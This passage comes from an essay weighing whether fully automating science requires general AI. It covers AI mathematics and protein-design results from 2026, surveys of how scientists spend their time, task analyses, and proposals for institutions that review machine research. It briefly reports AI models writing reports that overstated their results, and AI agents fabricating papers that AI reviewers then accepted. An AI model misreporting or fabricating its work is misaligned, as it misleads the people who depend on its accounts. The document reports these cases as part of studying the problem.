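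The workshop experiment is also old, and Lu and colleagues found that the papers improved as the underlying models did. However, they measured this with their own automated reviewer, which matched conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do. Its balanced accuracy on recent papers was only 66%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Mathematics and the Navier–Stokes problem

In mathematics, general models have gone much further. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they do not. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

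OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail what the staff did and what the AI agents did. After hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents then spent about 50 hours settling a related question about fluids without viscosity. Staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents from other problems to it and gave them the new result. Later, staff used an AI coding tool to collect each group's best ideas and shared them with the other groups.

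A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents working on Navier–Stokes had exchanged 2.7 million messages. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

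The agents also started from an idea that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed without AI. The pair built a solution from infinitely many well-behaved layers that together produce an infinite speed. But adding up the layers could make the outside force irregular, which the prize problem does not allow. The agents found a way to keep the force smooth. Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had used AI to solve closely related problems and announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI did. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from their work, but OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw it.

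People chose the problem, decided which lines of attack deserved more resources and passed ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine points out that people must also confirm that the statement Lean has checked is the one mathematicians meant to prove. The research was therefore not fully automated. Still, picking a problem from a famous list takes little judgement, and mathematicians had failed for decades to find the proof, so it would be strange to insist that the human share was the part that needed real intelligence.

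OpenAI says only that the model is internal and much more capable than its GPT-6 Astra, and does not say whether it had special training in mathematics. It was more explicit about an earlier model, which disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for mathematics.

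### Protein design

Protein design allows a more direct comparison, because specialised and general models now do the same job. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) showed that OpenAI's general models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to all five target molecules. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

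The result shows that a general model can do work previously done by specialised ones, so it can't show that the work needs a general model. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes one such specialised model, GPT-4b micro, which learned mainly from protein data. Larger versions with more data improved predictably on protein benchmarks, much as language models improve with size, so scale can evidently help a specialised model too. GPT-4b micro isn't a pure example, though, because OpenAI built it from a small version of a general model.

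### Where general models fail

General models have done much worse when nobody has told them exactly what to look for. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training technique as effective as a recent human invention they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

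In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their findings, and the original researchers reviewed and rejected both papers. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the study tests companies' claims about AI that improves itself. Two questions are a small sample, and researchers may be hard on an answer that differs from their own, though they are also best placed to notice that a paper has missed the point.

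Other researchers have tested judgement separately from the ability to carry out a project. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reran the test and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

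These figures are imprecise. With 92 independent pairs, random guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. The apparent decline between August and November may be noise. The test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposals will succeed. Still, the results are no evidence that skill at choosing research has improved as fast as skill at mathematics.

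One explanation is that judging research draws on most of human intelligence. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) lean towards this view in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. They accept that AI can do much of what scientists now do, perhaps including the work behind the great majority of papers, which extend or recombine existing ideas. Their system, Denario, found the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of unphysical behaviour, after people asked it to look for them. But they consider framing meaningful questions and recognising when a result matters "deeply human".

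A more mundane explanation is a lack of feedback. A computer can check a proof within minutes, so a model can practise on millions of examples, but it takes years to learn whether a research proposal was good. Kong and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole research process, with AI performing best on structured tasks whose results can be checked externally. If this explanation is right, models need more practice at choosing problems, not a wider range of abilities.

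The failures fit either explanation. The models that failed are among the most general ever built, so current models' breadth is clearly not enough for good research judgement. A defender of the requirement claim can reply that these models are still not general enough.

### Generality used and generality required

A research system uses generality if it runs on a model that can also do many unrelated things. Research requires generality only if no system without it could do the same work. Many people wake up to an alarm on a smartphone, which can also take photographs and give directions, but an alarm clock that can do neither would also wake them.

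The AI Scientist uses general models, as do the agents that design proteins, and the Navier–Stokes agents probably do too. Developers have financial reasons to build on general models even if a specialised one would be enough. A company that has already paid to train a general model can sell it to lawyers, programmers and schools, then try it on fluid equations for little more than the cost of running it. A specialised model for fluid equations would need its own budget and have few customers. General models now get the best results partly because more money has gone into them.

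Training on broad material may also help a model learn. Few fields have enough text of their own to teach a model to read papers, follow instructions and write code, so it has to learn these skills from other material. This is the best reason to think that generality is more than convenient. But a model might need broad material during training without needing broad abilities afterwards.

Competition mathematics offers a rough comparison between specialised and general systems. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five, working from the problems in ordinary language. But the specialised systems had come close to that score a year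 earlier, so it is hard to believe that only a general model could have reached it.

Adam, a specialised system, did not need general intelligence partly because King's team supplied it. The biologists knew which questions about yeast were open, which facts belonged in the model and when to test a result again. Defenders of the claim that automating science requires general intelligence can therefore argue that it was present throughout, in the people. Adam, Eve and AlphaFold refute their claim only for the steps the systems carried out themselves.

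If the model behind the Navier–Stokes result was not a general AI, then finding even the hardest kind of proof does not require one. Nobody has shown that this model could, for instance, run a company or bring up a child as well as a person can. If it was not general, the claim that fully automating science requires general AI has to rest on choosing problems, forming new concepts and judging what to believe, and on any field that studies people.

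### What would count as evidence

The best evidence against the requirement claim would be a real version of the sealed institute for soil fungi that ran for years but did badly at most other cognitive work. A short run would be much weaker evidence, because its designers might have supplied the first few questions.

An experiment could give an answer sooner. Researchers could take a general model that does good research on fungi and use its output to train a second model that knows only mycology, some neighbouring sciences and the language needed to write about them. They would check that the second model was narrow, for example that it could not draft a contract or follow the plot of a novel. Both models would then get the same equipment, computing budget and freedom to choose a question, and mycologists would grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

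If the narrow model did as well as the general one, that would be strong evidence against the requirement claim for that field. If it ran experiments equally well but chose worse questions, and its choices got worse with each unrelated subject the researchers left out, that would support the claim. The researchers would have to decide in advance which subjects count as unrelated. Otherwise a defender of the claim could explain away the narrow model's success by calling whatever it still knew "general", and a critic could explain away its poor choices by saying that whatever it lacked was part of mycology.

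Repeated failure of specialised research systems would also support the claim, if several groups spent as much on them as companies now spend on general ones and all got stuck at the same step. The mistakes would also have to come from missing knowledge of things outside the field, as when a system for studying crop diseases wastes a year because it has no information about why farmers misreport their harvests. Bad engineering might explain one such failure, but probably not a long series of them.

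Another famous theorem proved by a general model would be little evidence that research needs generality, because it would again show only that generality was used. Finding that models with better research judgement also tend to be better at cooking advice and crossword puzzles would not help either, because larger models with more training improve at most things together, whether or not one ability depends on another.

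The narrow model in the experiment with fungi would exist only because a general model taught it, so someone defending the need for generality could argue that building the system requires it, even if running the system does not. This claim about how people can develop research machines is weaker than the claim that such a machine must itself be a general AI. It also needs further support, because the model that did the teaching might not have been a general AI either.

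## Automating everything scientists do

Working scientists teach students, manage staff and please donors, none of which happens at the sealed institute for soil fungi. Research takes up less than half of a typical professor's week. If fully automating science includes automating the rest of that week, the claim that it requires a general AI becomes much easier to defend, for reasons that have little to do with how hard research is.

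### How scientists spend their time

*The national survey of academic researchers* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2026) asked 4,388 professors at about 150 American research universities how they expected to divide their working hours over the next five years. They expected to work 49.4 hours a week on average.

| Activity | Share of hours |
|---|---|
| Research, including supervising others | 36% |
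| Teaching and advising | 26% |
| Administration | 15% |
| Raising money for research | 8% |
| Clinical practice | 8% |
| Other | 7% |

Only 3.33% of the invited professors completed the survey, and people may misjudge how they will spend their time. But the respondents had publication and grant records similar to their colleagues', and an earlier survey at a single university found similar results. According to Inside Iowa State's *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent* (2019), tenured and tenure-track staff worked 54.8 hours a week and spent 21.6 of those hours (39%) on research and creative work. They spent slightly longer on teaching, including 8.8 hours on mentoring student researchers, advising and developing courses.

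Professors are not typical of all scientists. In 2021, 42% of Americans with doctorates in science or engineering worked at educational institutions and 37% worked for businesses, where they presumably did less teaching.

Scientists also spend a good deal of their research time on paperwork. The *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) collected answers from 13,453 principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects. On federally funded projects, they spent 57.7% of their research time on active research, 15.4% on writing proposals, 13.6% on administration after winning a grant, 7.6% on reports and 5.7% on administration before the award. A 2005 survey of 6,295 investigators had nearly the same result. The 2012 survey covered 23 kinds of administrative duty, such as animal welfare reviews, patents and export controls, and the average investigator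 had dealt with almost nine of them within a year.

The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) still puts the administrative share at more than 40% of research time. People sometimes quote such figures as a share of all working time, which implies much more time spent on administration. For instance, Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* (2026) cites a former US National Institutes of Health official as saying that scientists spend roughly 45% of "their time" on administration.

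The two large surveys can be combined only roughly. The professors in Myers's survey spent 44% of their week on research and fundraising. If 57.7% of that time was active research, it took up about a quarter of the week, or 12 to 13 hours. If they had already counted all their paperwork under other headings, active research took up 36% of the week, or about 18 hours.

Scientists have studied proposal writing more closely than any other part of this work. Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists in the United States. The average proposal took its principal investigator 116 hours and the other investigators a combined 55 hours, and proposals that took longer were no more likely to be funded. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed applicants in Britain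 and received answers from 448, or 9% of those they asked. The median principal investigator had spent 25 days on an application and the median co-investigator six. Between 19% and 31% of applications succeeded, depending on the scheme.

Applicants surveyed by Pollitt and colleagues also reported spending 30% of that time writing the main case for support and 9% on the budget. Another 28% went on background reading, preliminary data analysis and research design, which a scientist would have to do even with unlimited funding, and 80% of applicants said applying had helped refine their thinking. Grant writing therefore belongs partly to the research function and partly to the wider scientific enterprise, and a machine that took over only the research function would still do some of the work that now goes into a proposal.

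### The tasks of a medical scientist

Surveys of working hours show how much time scientists spend on each kind of work, but not what abilities the work requires. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, is more useful for that. Its page *Medical Scientists, Except Epidemiologists* lists 14 tasks. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used this list in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* to argue that research jobs are harder to automate than they look.

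For each task, they judged whether someone could do it by abstract reasoning alone. They defined abstract reasoning as purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability, including writing reports, coding and proving theorems. The table gives their judgments, with O*NET's scores for how important each task is to the job.

| Task | Importance | Abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Handle toxic materials safely | 92 | No |
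| Evaluate the effects of drugs, pesticides, microorganisms and so on | 91 | No |
| Plan and direct studies of disease | 87 | No |
| Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | 87 | No |
| Standardise drug doses and manufacturing procedures | 82 | Yes |
| Develop methods and instruments, analyse data, present findings | 78 | No |
| Teach physicians, students and technicians | 78 | Yes |
| Study human and animal health | 77 | No |
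| Write journal articles | 75 | Yes |
| Write grant applications | 75 | Yes |
| Investigate the causes and spread of diseases | 73 | No |
| Use equipment such as electron microscopes | 70 | No |
| Develop health standards with public bodies and industry | 67 | Yes |
| Advise physicians, educators and others | 60 | Yes |

Six of the 14 tasks passed, including only one of the five most important. Weighting the tasks by importance makes little difference, since those six account for 40% of the total score.

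Erdil and Barnett then asked the language model GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that also need complex computer use, and those that need physical presence. They concluded that much of research involves physical work and "advanced agency". To automate research fully, an AI system would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with human teams, keep a complicated project going for a long time and handle physical objects.

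Erdil and Barnett argue that by the time AI can do all this well, it will also be feasible to automate most other jobs, and many routine ones will already have gone. They therefore reject the idea that AI will automate science first and everything else afterwards. Their article is more broadly about where the economic value of AI will come from. They estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, so they expect more value from automating work in general. They may be right about the value of automated research, but that doesn't determine what it would require.

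The argument about abilities is plausible, but the labels are guesses by two people and a language model, and medical science is unusually hands-on. A similar list for pure mathematicians would include no work with toxic materials or tissue samples. The conclusion is also weaker than the requirement claim, because an AI system could take over most jobs, including those of shop assistants, estate agents and IT staff, without being able to do the full range of human cognitive work. Erdil and Barnett defend something closer to a claim about timing, that most other jobs will become automatable no later than research.

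Four of the six tasks that passed in Erdil and Barnett's table lie outside research: teaching, applying for grants, developing standards with outside bodies and advising people. Most of the tasks that failed are research. Their case for breadth therefore depends mainly on research being physical and taking a long time, and much less on scientists having to deal with other people.

A scientist's dealings with other people may be harder to automate than their classification as abstract reasoning suggests. Teaching a technician a laboratory procedure often means showing her how to hold the pipette. A meeting with a health department is conducted in words, but a scientist who wants the department to change its rules has to know what its officials fear and whom they trust.

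### Which labels 2026 has overtaken

A "no" in the table means only that a task takes more than abstract reasoning. Machines may still be able to do it. The robot Eve, for example, was doing part of the second task on the list, testing drug compounds, a decade before Erdil and Barnett wrote.

The results of 2026 have made the most difference to work that a scientist can do entirely on a computer, which is GPT-4.5's middle group. AI agents have done all the engineering for two open-ended research projects, and thousands of them worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem for days. Long projects and ordinary software are therefore much weaker obstacles than in 2025. Developing methods and analysing data, which Erdil and Barnett marked "no", are now largely within reach where the research needs no laboratory. Planning studies is more doubtful. Agents can write a detailed plan, but they are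 still poor at judging which studies are worth doing, and directing a study of human patients involves much more than a plan.

The labels for physical work have held up better. The agents behind these results worked entirely on computers, so their success is no evidence that machines can handle toxic materials, prepare tissue or use a range of unfamiliar instruments. Laboratory robots do physical work, but Eve, for example, could only run the kind of test it was built for. All three tasks require more than abstract reasoning, however good the reasoning becomes, so the label "no" is still correct for them.

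### Why the requirement claim becomes nearly trivial

The O*NET page also lists broader activities that medical scientists share with many other workers, such as coaching, building teams, scheduling other people's work and maintaining relationships. Of the medical scientists who answered O*NET's questions, 84% had face-to-face discussions every day and 78% were in constant contact with others. Some of this work might disappear if no scientist were human, but it is part of science as people practise it now.

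With the whole list in view, the requirement claim follows in a few steps:

1. To automate the scientific enterprise fully, machines must do every kind of work that people in science do, and do it at least as well.
2. That work includes teaching, persuading, negotiating, managing people, writing for the public and handling equipment, as well as research in every field.
3. Most other jobs consist of some mixture of the same kinds of work.
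4. Machines that can do all of it can therefore do nearly every kind of human work, including nearly every kind of cognitive work.
5. A system that can do the full range of human cognitive work at human level is, by definition, a general AI.

The list draws on many occupations. Scientists who apply for grants have to persuade strangers to give them money, as salesmen and charity fundraisers do. Those who run laboratories hire people, settle quarrels and occasionally dismiss someone. Explaining a vaccine on the radio is a journalist's work, and agreeing a safety standard with a reluctant industry is close to diplomacy. For medical professors, the list even includes treating patients. If a machine must do all of this at human level, saying that it can do everything scientists do means little more than saying that it is a general AI.

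The conclusion is true, but we learn almost nothing from it about scientific discovery, because it depends on tasks such as mentoring and fundraising that are not specific to science. The same argument applies to a large hospital, a school system or the film industry, which also employ people to teach, negotiate, manage, write and use equipment. In this sense, almost any large human institution is AI-complete.

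The doubtful step is the fourth, because being able to do one kind of work in one setting doesn't guarantee being able to do it in another. Science includes nearly every kind of work, but only some examples of each. A machine might negotiate the price of a microscope well but be useless at negotiating a ceasefire, or teach immunology to medical students but be unable to teach a five-year-old to read.

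The case for AI-completeness is stronger for tasks in which other people can raise any subject. A doctoral student may come to her supervisor about a failed experiment, then mention that her visa is about to expire, that her father is ill and that she is thinking of leaving science. A good supervisor has to respond sensibly to all of it. Yampolskiy's proof that the Turing test is AI-complete relies on the judge being free to ask anything, and a student can ask her mentor nearly anything too. Some supervisors, however, refuse to discuss anything except the experiments, and mentoring is a much narrower task if a machine only has to match them. How much general ability science requires therefore depends partly on how well machines must do the human side of the work.

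### A collection of narrow systems

The argument shows that machines must cover the list between them, but not that any single machine must. Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes how a collection of machines might do so. Drexler pictures advanced AI as a growing set of services, each performing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can expand to cover work that nobody planned for. He calls this "comprehensive AI services". No single service has to be a general agent that understands the whole and pursues its own goals.

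Much of what scientists do suits this arrangement. Most of the 23 administrative duties in the survey by Schneider and colleagues have their own forms and rules. One service could prepare budgets, another could check a protocol against radiation rules, and a third could teach organic chemistry, with none needing the others' expertise.

The difficulty comes when tasks depend on one another. Suppose a student's main experiment fails in the third year of her doctorate. Her supervisor has to decide whether the idea or the technique was at fault, whether the grant will last long enough for another attempt, what to tell the funder, and whether the student can cope with a second failure. Four services could each answer one of these questions, but the best answer to each depends on the other three. A cheap repeat of the experiment may make scientific sense but still be the wrong choice for a student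 who is close to giving up.

Another service would have to weigh the answers against one another. If doing this well required understanding the science, the finances and the student, that service would start to resemble the general AI that the collection was supposed to avoid. Drexler's defenders can reply that coordination often requires less understanding than this. Human institutions coordinate through budgets, deadlines, committees and rules of thumb, and hardly anyone in a university understands more than a small part of its work. Drexler's defenders can also reply that the services could pass the problem back and forth until their answers fitted together.

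Whether this refutes the requirement claim depends on what counts as one system. In his subtitle, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, Drexler treats the collection as a form of general intelligence. If the collection counts as a single system, it is a general AI because it can do the full range of cognitive work, and the requirement claim still holds. If a general AI has to be a single model or agent, the claim is no longer trivial and could be false. Defining general AI by the range of work it can do allows either reading.

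Many of today's teams of agents consist of copies of one general model with different instructions, unlike the narrow services in Drexler's proposal. We can learn from these teams how to organise a general model, but not whether narrow models would have been enough to do the same work.

### Laboratory work and a purely cognitive AI

The word "nearly" is also needed because science includes physical work, which many definitions of general AI leave out. In O*NET's survey, 43% of medical scientists used their hands continually or almost continually, and 64% wore protective equipment every day.

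If general AI is purely cognitive, automating everything scientists do requires capable robots as well as general AI. General AI is then necessary but not sufficient, so building it is not equivalent to automating science. If general AI must also include physical skill, the two are equivalent.

Engineers could reduce the gap by redesigning laboratories. Many instruments have knobs, lids and screens because people operate them with their hands and eyes, but a machine could send instructions directly to a suitable instrument. The robot scientists Adam and Eve worked this way, with equipment built around a few standard operations. But somebody has to install that equipment, repair it and replace it when the research changes. Fieldwork is harder to redesign because geologists, for example, have to collect samples wherever the rocks are. An AI system could also hire people to do the physical work,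 but that would not be full automation.

### One scientist and an institution

No scientist does everything on these lists, and probably few have a week that matches their profession's average. Professors in the survey by Myers and colleagues spend an average of 8% of the week on clinical practice, but many never see a patient and some see patients for much of the week. Likewise, the principal investigator on a British grant application spends about four times as long on it as a co-investigator does.

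Much of the management of science is a separate job. The tasks listed in *Natural Sciences Managers* include hiring and evaluating researchers, preparing project proposals and explaining results to clients. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics adds drawing up budgets and keeping laboratories supplied. Scientists think they could hand over more of this work. Respondents to the survey by Schneider and colleagues estimated that adequate administrative help would reduce the paperwork on federal projects from 42% of their research time to about 31%, saving them roughly four hours a week.

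So a machine that does everything on the list has to match an institution, a much higher standard than matching a person. If "human level" means equal to one able person, a human-level general AI could not treat cancer patients, prove theorems, run a finance office and repair a mass spectrometer, because no one person can do all of that. To replace the whole institution, a single system would have to resemble Yampolskiy's stronger oracle, which can do anything that any human can do.

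A general AI that can learn as people do would make it easier to automate everything scientists do. Its owners could copy it many times and train each copy for a different job, much as a university employs chemists, accountants and technicians who all began with the same broad ability to learn. A copy would be a specialist by the time it started work, but could retrain if its job disappeared. Each of Drexler's services lacks that versatility, and other services would have to replace it.

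The institutional standard therefore makes the requirement claim harder to prove than the list of tasks suggests. People with different specialities can run science together, so we can't assume that a single machine must have all their abilities. But human specialists share a general ability that narrow programs lack. A chemist can cover a colleague's lecture, notice that a student is unhappy and learn to manage a budget when she becomes head of department. Institutions constantly rely on this ability, usually without including it in job descriptions, so a list of official tasks probably understates how much of it the work requires.

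The standard for automating one scientist's job can be far lower, depending on the job. A mathematician at a research institute, for example, may have no students, laboratory or grants to manage. A machine could do all of her work and still be unable to run a biology department.

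## Whether machine science would need grants, mentors and public trust

The argument that automating the scientific enterprise requires a general AI depends on the premise that machines would have to do every task scientists do now. But many of those tasks exist because scientists are human. Scientists retire, so they have to train successors, and they have little time to read, so somebody has to choose what is worth reading. Suppose that sealed institutes like the one for soil fungi took over research in every field and sent their results to one another. Some of the tasks would vanish, so no machine would need to be able to do them. Others would change, perhaps becoming easier. A few might have to stay with people, in which case science could not be fully automated, however capable the machines were.

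Most tasks have parts of all three kinds. The last column of the table assumes that people still own the machines and are affected by the results.

| Task | What it does for science | What vanishes | What returns in another form | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant writing | Divides up money and equipment | Writing to impress a panel | Sharing out computing time and instruments | Setting budgets and broad goals |
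| Mentoring | Trains successors | Teaching each new researcher from the beginning | Training models for new fields | Learning, if people are to understand the results |
| Laboratory management | Coordinates work | Hiring, careers and quarrels | Assigning work to agents and equipment | Legal responsibility |
| Peer review | Catches errors and directs attention | Finding willing volunteers | Checks by independent systems | Deciding which checks to trust |
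| Public communication | Wins consent, money and users | Very little | Explaining results on demand | Consenting, paying and choosing what to use |

### Grants, mentoring and management

Lovén (2026) argues in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* that the main institutions of modern science, whatever their origins, now serve to manage a shortage of qualified human attention. A grant panel, for example, can read only so many proposals, so it relies on quick signs of merit. AI makes those signs less useful, because it can give any proposal the vocabulary, structure and citations of a fundable one.

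Machines would still have to share scarce resources. Two institutes might want the same telescope on the same night, and computing time costs money. But machines might not need anything like a grant proposal. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that people should design institutions for machine research rather than simply give AI agents roles in institutions copied from human science. A traditional grant combines a decision about which problems matter with a judgement of the proposed method and the people who would use it. Törnberg thinks this reflects a shortage of able researchers, and he would separate the decision from the judgement. Institutions run by people would set goals and fund them. Agents would choose how to pursue those goals and be rewarded for independently validated progress.

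He warns that such rewards could make agents pursue measurable progress and miss unexpected discoveries, so he would leave room for open-ended exploration. Under his scheme, somebody must also decide how much computing time each group of agents gets before it has made any progress. Machines may not be good at making such decisions yet. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers tended to select the proposals that people had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o did not. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

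Mentoring would change more. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a company staffed entirely by general AIs, whose owners could copy their best engineer "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". He is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such companies will work, but copying is the safest part of it because people can already copy any program. This also applies to narrow systems, since a copy of a program that covers only soil fungi contains everything in the original. Machines would therefore not need a mentor's abilities to replace themselves.

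Copying a model can't supply knowledge that no machine has yet, so each new field would still need a newly trained model. But training a model has little in common with advising a student. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, while ten students trained by the same professor become scientists with somewhat different habits and blind spots.

People might also want teachers for themselves. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) describe AI-designed gravitational wave detectors that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than the ones hundreds of researchers have developed over the past few decades. Krenn and his collaborators could confirm the designs by calculation, but after half a year of study they still did not understand why the designs worked. Krenn and Champion therefore propose building AI teachers that would explain machine discoveries,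 set exercises and track what students had understood. Without such teachers, the sealed institutes could go on making discoveries, but people would understand fewer and fewer of them.

Much of a laboratory head's work arises because staff have careers, families and disagreements. Software has none of these, but it still needs coordination. Jimenez and colleagues describe a research group made of AI agents, in which one proposes models, another criticises them, a third tests them against data and a "controller" directs the rest. Coordination can become harder quickly as a team grows. The software engineer Frederick Brooks pointed out in 1975 that a team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends this model to teams of people and AI systems. Ten people form 45 pairs, while the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes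 proof form about 50 million. That many agents can't all consult one another, and OpenAI's staff did some of the coordinating in that project.

Machine science would remove the need for most of the social skills in management, such as noticing that a technician is unhappy. A controller would still need the scientific judgement to decide which lines of research deserve more agents, and current models are still poor at that.

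### Checking results

Peer review catches errors, but it also "rations expert attention", as Lovén (2026) writes in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*. Machines that could read everything would have less need to ration their attention, but they would still make errors that review could catch.

*Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* (Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) describes mathematically what a reviewer adds. Each scientist has observed only part of the world and formed an internal picture of it. The author's picture is z₁, the reviewer's is z₂, and a paper is w. Without review, the papers in circulation follow the distribution p(w | z₁), so they reflect only what their authors believe. If the reviewer accepts or rejects papers according to how well they fit her own picture, the accepted papers come to approximate p(w | z₁, z₂), which reflects what both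 scientists know without either having to share all her data.

This model requires the scientists to differ from one another, but not to be human. If the author and the reviewer are copies of one AI model with the same data, z₂ adds nothing to z₁. The reviewer might catch a calculation error but not a mistaken belief that both of them hold. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* raises a similar worry. It predicts that AI systems will become valuable reviewers fairly soon, but argues against giving them the final decision until AI can make discoveries from start to finish. Current systems tend to converge on the same judgements, so even if each one outperformed a human reviewer, a panel of them might be worse at correcting its own errors.

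To keep reviews independent, Törnberg would require reviewers to come from different operators (the people or organisations that run the agents) and, where possible, from different model families. Reviewers would record their assessments before seeing anyone else's. Human scientists review partly out of professional duty and concern for their reputations, but an agent's reputation is worth little because its operator can copy or replace the agent. Törnberg therefore proposes a system he calls "evaluate-to-publish". An operator pays for each submission in credits, which it gets when its agents do acceptable work as reviewers or editors of other papers. Papers that need more checking require more credits.

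Operators might try to earn credits with superficial reviews or trade favours with one another, so Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews too. He would also judge whether a result is sound separately from whether it is important. Human journals have often turned away replications and negative results because space and readers' time were limited. Automated systems could search a much larger record, so it could include every sound result, with importance used only for ranking. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that follows several of these rules. He offers it as an illustration, not as evidence that the rules work, and proposes testing such rules by giving different ones to matched groups of agents.

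Human reviewers are becoming scarcer relative to the number of submissions. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that article submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

Achim's economic model shows how making research easier to produce could reduce verified knowledge. Editors can't directly see how good a researcher is, but they can see how ambitious a paper is, and weaker researchers find ambitious work hard to imitate. AI makes it easier to imitate. Editors must then either demand even more ambitious papers, which take longer to review, or stop trying to tell researchers apart and spend more of their reviewers' time on weak work. Reviewers' effort then achieves less, so they offer less of it. If editors can observe quality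 directly, however, making research easier never reduces verified knowledge in the model. The problem therefore comes from the difficulty of judging quality, and it should be much smaller in fields with automatic checks, such as mathematics.

Better tools could help fields without such checks. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a filter that rejects as many invalid AI-generated solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid ones it rejects below a set limit. Experts then read mostly promising candidates. The filter helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands program, which connects number theory with other parts of mathematics.

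Careless automation could make matters worse. In a model by Liu and colleagues, authors choose between exploratory research and work aimed at getting accepted, while reviewers choose between careful checking and judging by surface signs. When enough authors aim at acceptance, the growing number of submissions makes careful checking less worthwhile. When enough reviewers judge by surface signs, exploratory research is no longer worthwhile for authors. The community can then get stuck publishing a great deal and discovering little, because nobody gains by changing alone. The model uses illustrative numbers, so it shows only that this is possible.

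Experiments that Liu and colleagues cite make the danger more plausible. In one, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that other agents had fabricated without doing any experiments. In another, auditors looking for hidden flaws in AI-written research were right 53.7% of the time when they saw only the manuscript and 81.5% when they also had records of how the work was done. Machines can log every step of their research, which people rarely do, so machine science might be easier to check than human science if reviewers looked at the logs.

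### Consent, money and use

Scientists talk to the public to recruit study volunteers, justify their funding and persuade people to use their findings. A machine could talk to the public instead. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes AI agents that carried out whole studies with human participants, and concludes that such a system can produce valid knowledge without human-like understanding. The paper also calls for clear rules about responsibility, to maintain public trust. An agent can write a consent form and answer questions about it, but it can't consent for a volunteer or decide for a farmer whether to plant a new variety of wheat.

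Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, apply similar reasoning to the choice of research aims. They assume for the sake of argument that AI is better than people at the core tasks of science, and imagine an AI that could predict an election with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They think major research priorities also need this kind of authority. People could let AI propose an agenda and make routine choices, but would have to keep real power to reject its proposals.

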